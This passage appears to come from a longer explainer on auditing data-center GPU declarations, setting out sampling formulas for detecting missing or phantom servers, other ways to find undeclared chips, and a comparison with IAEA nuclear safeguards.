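| Everything agrees, but the ledger names another buyer | The operator bought the GPU secondhand | Somebody diverted it from the first buyer | The bill of sale |

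Even an honest operator will probably have some mismatches. If the declaration had as many outdated serial numbers as in the earlier example, about 19 in 10,000, an auditor who checked 472 GPUs would find about one on average. A repair order should resolve such a mismatch. If an entire server is missing, the auditor should stop sampling and count the whole site.

The auditor should not depend on the operator for its next contract, and the operator should have no say in who conducts the audit. Otherwise, an auditor sympathetic to the operator could carry out all six steps and overlook the results.

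### How many GPUs to check

Suppose a fraction f of the GPUs in a long list are phantom chips and the auditor picks n entries at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being a real GPU. The probability that all n are real is (1 − f)^n, so the probability of finding at least one phantom is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the entries are phantoms and the auditor checks 59, the probability of finding none is 0.95^59, or about 4.8 percent. The auditor therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent are phantoms, the auditor needs 299 checks for the same chance. The required sample grows quickly as the share of phantoms falls:

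| Share of phantom entries | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For 95 percent confidence, dividing 3 by the share of phantom entries gives nearly the same sample sizes. The length of the list matters little if it is much longer than the sample, so 59 checks work about as well for 800,000 GPUs as for 8,000.

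The formula assumes that checking a phantom always exposes it. If a check exposes a phantom only with probability d, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − fd)^n. With 5 percent phantoms and checks that expose a phantom half the time, 59 checks give a 78 percent chance, and the auditor needs 119 to get back to 95 percent. If the replicas are good enough to pass a visual inspection, d is close to zero for that kind of check, and an auditor could look at every box in the warehouse without finding a phantom.

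#### Why servers are the right unit

The formula also assumes that the picks are independent. Eight GPUs in one server usually aren't independent, because an operator that sells the server sells all eight. If the first GPU is there, the other seven probably are too, so checking them adds little information about missing servers.

Suppose 5 percent of the declared servers are missing and an auditor checks all 64 GPUs in eight randomly chosen servers. The auditor has made eight independent picks, so the chance of finding a missing server is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34 percent. Treating the 64 GPUs as independent picks would overstate that chance as 96 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a missing server, the auditor has to visit 59 servers.

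Those 59 servers contain 472 GPUs, and once the auditor has connected a cable to a server, reading all eight serial numbers takes hardly longer than reading one. Reading all eight helps if the operator sold single GPUs from many different servers. If 1 percent of the GPUs were missing this way, 472 checks would give about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing GPU.

#### Small numbers of missing servers

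For a limited number of servers, it is better to work with the number of missing ones than with a percentage. If D of N servers are missing, the sample needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one is approximately:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/D))

For 1,000 servers, this gives 59 checks if 50 are missing, 259 if ten are missing and 950 if only one is. In the earlier cluster of 128 servers with one missing, a sample of 59 has a 46 percent chance of including the missing one. The auditor would need to check 122 for a 95 percent chance, so it would be simpler to check all 128.

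Repeated audits help because the operator has to avoid detection in every one. If an auditor draws a new sample of 59 from the same 128 servers every year, the chance of finding the missing server rises to about 84 percent after three years. This holds only if the operator cannot fill the gap before each visit.

The auditor also has to open enough servers. Suppose 5 percent of the servers are replicas that pass every electronic check, and the auditor opens ten of the 59 selected. The chance that at least one of the ten is a replica is only about 40 percent. If the GPUs support attestation, the auditor can rely on it for most servers and open fewer. If they don't, the auditor has to open all 59 to keep the 95 percent chance of finding a replica.

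### Finding omitted chips

None of these samples can reveal omitted chips, which have no entry in the declaration and therefore no chance of selection.

To find undeclared servers, the auditor has to start from something other than the declaration. Financial auditors checking warehouse stock look for a sample of listed items on the shelves, then pick other items from the shelves and check that they are listed. In a data center, the auditor can choose rack positions at random from a floor plan and check whether each server there is in the declaration.

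#### Purchase and repair records

The manufacturer's ledger is probably the best starting point, because it can reveal deliveries that the operator didn't declare. Repair records can reveal GPUs missing from the ledger because the operator bought them secondhand. If an operator hid 200 GPUs and had to replace 5 percent a year, it would need about ten replacements a year. Each warranty claim would give the manufacturer the serial number of an undeclared GPU. The operator could avoid this by throwing away the broken GPUs, but it would lose the value of the warranty.

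Server makers can also trace a server after somebody finds it. Bloomberg reported that a data center in Shanghai had NVIDIA Blackwell hardware, and the server maker Gigabyte later confirmed that the servers had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. An auditor could then check whether the Malaysian customer's declaration still lists those servers. If it does, their chips would be phantoms in Malaysia and omitted chips in Shanghai.

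#### Empty positions

If a declaration lists four GPUs in a server with eight positions, the auditor should check the other four. Redfish may show them as "Absent", but the auditor has to open the server to be sure. This check can find GPUs that are in a declared server but missing from the declaration. An empty position can also be a sign that a GPU has moved to an undeclared server, although the operator may be waiting for a spare. The check can't be used on undeclared servers, because the auditor doesn't know what positions they have.

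#### Walking through the site

An inspector on foot can find servers that aren't connected to any network. In the Supermicro design with four servers per rack, a cluster of 128 servers fills 32 racks, so an extra rack of the same kind would be easy to notice. The inspector needs access to every room, including storage and repair areas, and should compare the floor plan with the building, since an operator could leave a room off the plan. The inspection will not find servers kept at another site.

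#### Network connections

The switches on the management network keep lists of the devices connected to them. If those lists show 140 BMCs but the declaration has only 128 servers, the operator has to explain the other twelve BMCs, which may belong to ordinary servers without GPUs. The operator controls the switches, so the inspector should also follow some of the cables.

A single hidden server may have no network connection, but a large group of GPUs that train a model together is harder to isolate because the GPUs need fast connections to one another. Those connections require more switches and cables, which the operator has to buy and install somewhere.

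#### Power and cooling

Power capacity limits how many servers a site can hold. Suppose a site can draw 20 megawatts, of which cooling and other equipment use 3. If the operator declares 1,000 eight-GPU servers that each draw up to 14.5 kilowatts, those servers account for at most 14.5 megawatts. An inspector can then calculate that the remaining 2.5 megawatts could power about 172 undeclared servers, with 1,376 GPUs. Operators often build spare capacity for later growth, so the unused power doesn't show that such servers exist.

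Measured power use is less helpful for detecting small omissions, because ordinary changes in workload can hide them. It is better at revealing a large omission, such as a second hall, particularly if the electricity company supplies the readings.

An operator can defeat any one of these methods, but it's harder to defeat them together. A single server in a back room may escape all of them, but a cluster of several thousand GPUs is harder to hide because it needs suppliers, technicians, fast networking, megawatts of electricity and a building.

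### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem when it checks whether countries have diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. The closest parallel is a power reactor, where the fuel comes in assemblies that each have an identification number. The operator keeps records of the assemblies, the country reports to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. The IAEA calls this item accounting because the inspectors count whole objects. At a plant that processes uranium as powder or gas, they have to measure amounts instead.

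Several IAEA practices would suit an audit of GPUs. Inspectors choose samples based on the probability they want of detecting a missing quantity. They also use seals and cameras between visits so they don't have to verify everything again each time. An auditor could do the same with servers in a warehouse by testing each server once and sealing its box. The seal would have to break when somebody removes it, because a hair dryer can loosen an ordinary sticker. Servers in use are harder to seal because technicians need to repair them.

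The comparison is weaker in other respects. Nuclear fuel emits radiation that inspectors can detect with instruments, and spent fuel in a storage pool also gives off a blue glow that they can examine from above. A GPU has no comparable signal when it is switched off. When it is on, it can prove its identity only if it has a protected key and somebody can check its response.

Nuclear fuel is also harder to move than GPUs. An assembly for a typical large reactor weighs more than half a ton, and spent fuel is so radioactive that workers need heavy shielding to transport it, while two people with a trolley can move a 168-kilogram GPU server. Such a reactor usually has between 150 and 250 assemblies in its core and refuels every one or two years. An operator with 10,000 GPUs might replace ten every week. An auditor of GPUs therefore has many more items to follow, and they move more often.

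The IAEA's reference amount for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a first bomb. Governments have not agreed on such an amount for AI chips, and any number would become outdated as chips improve. One could borrow the limit from the American remote-access rule, which equals about 750 H100s, or 94 eight-GPU servers. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of that many servers out of 1,000, an auditor would need to check about 32. To have the same chance of detecting the loss of a single server, the auditor would need to check 950.

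Nuclear inspectors have also missed what countries did not declare. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly checked declared material at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, while Iraq carried out secret nuclear work in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA later developed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test the samples for particles of uranium or plutonium, which may remain after the equipment is gone. GPUs leave no such particles, so if an operator removes its hidden servers before an inspection, the inspector has to rely on purchase records, electricity bills and empty racks.
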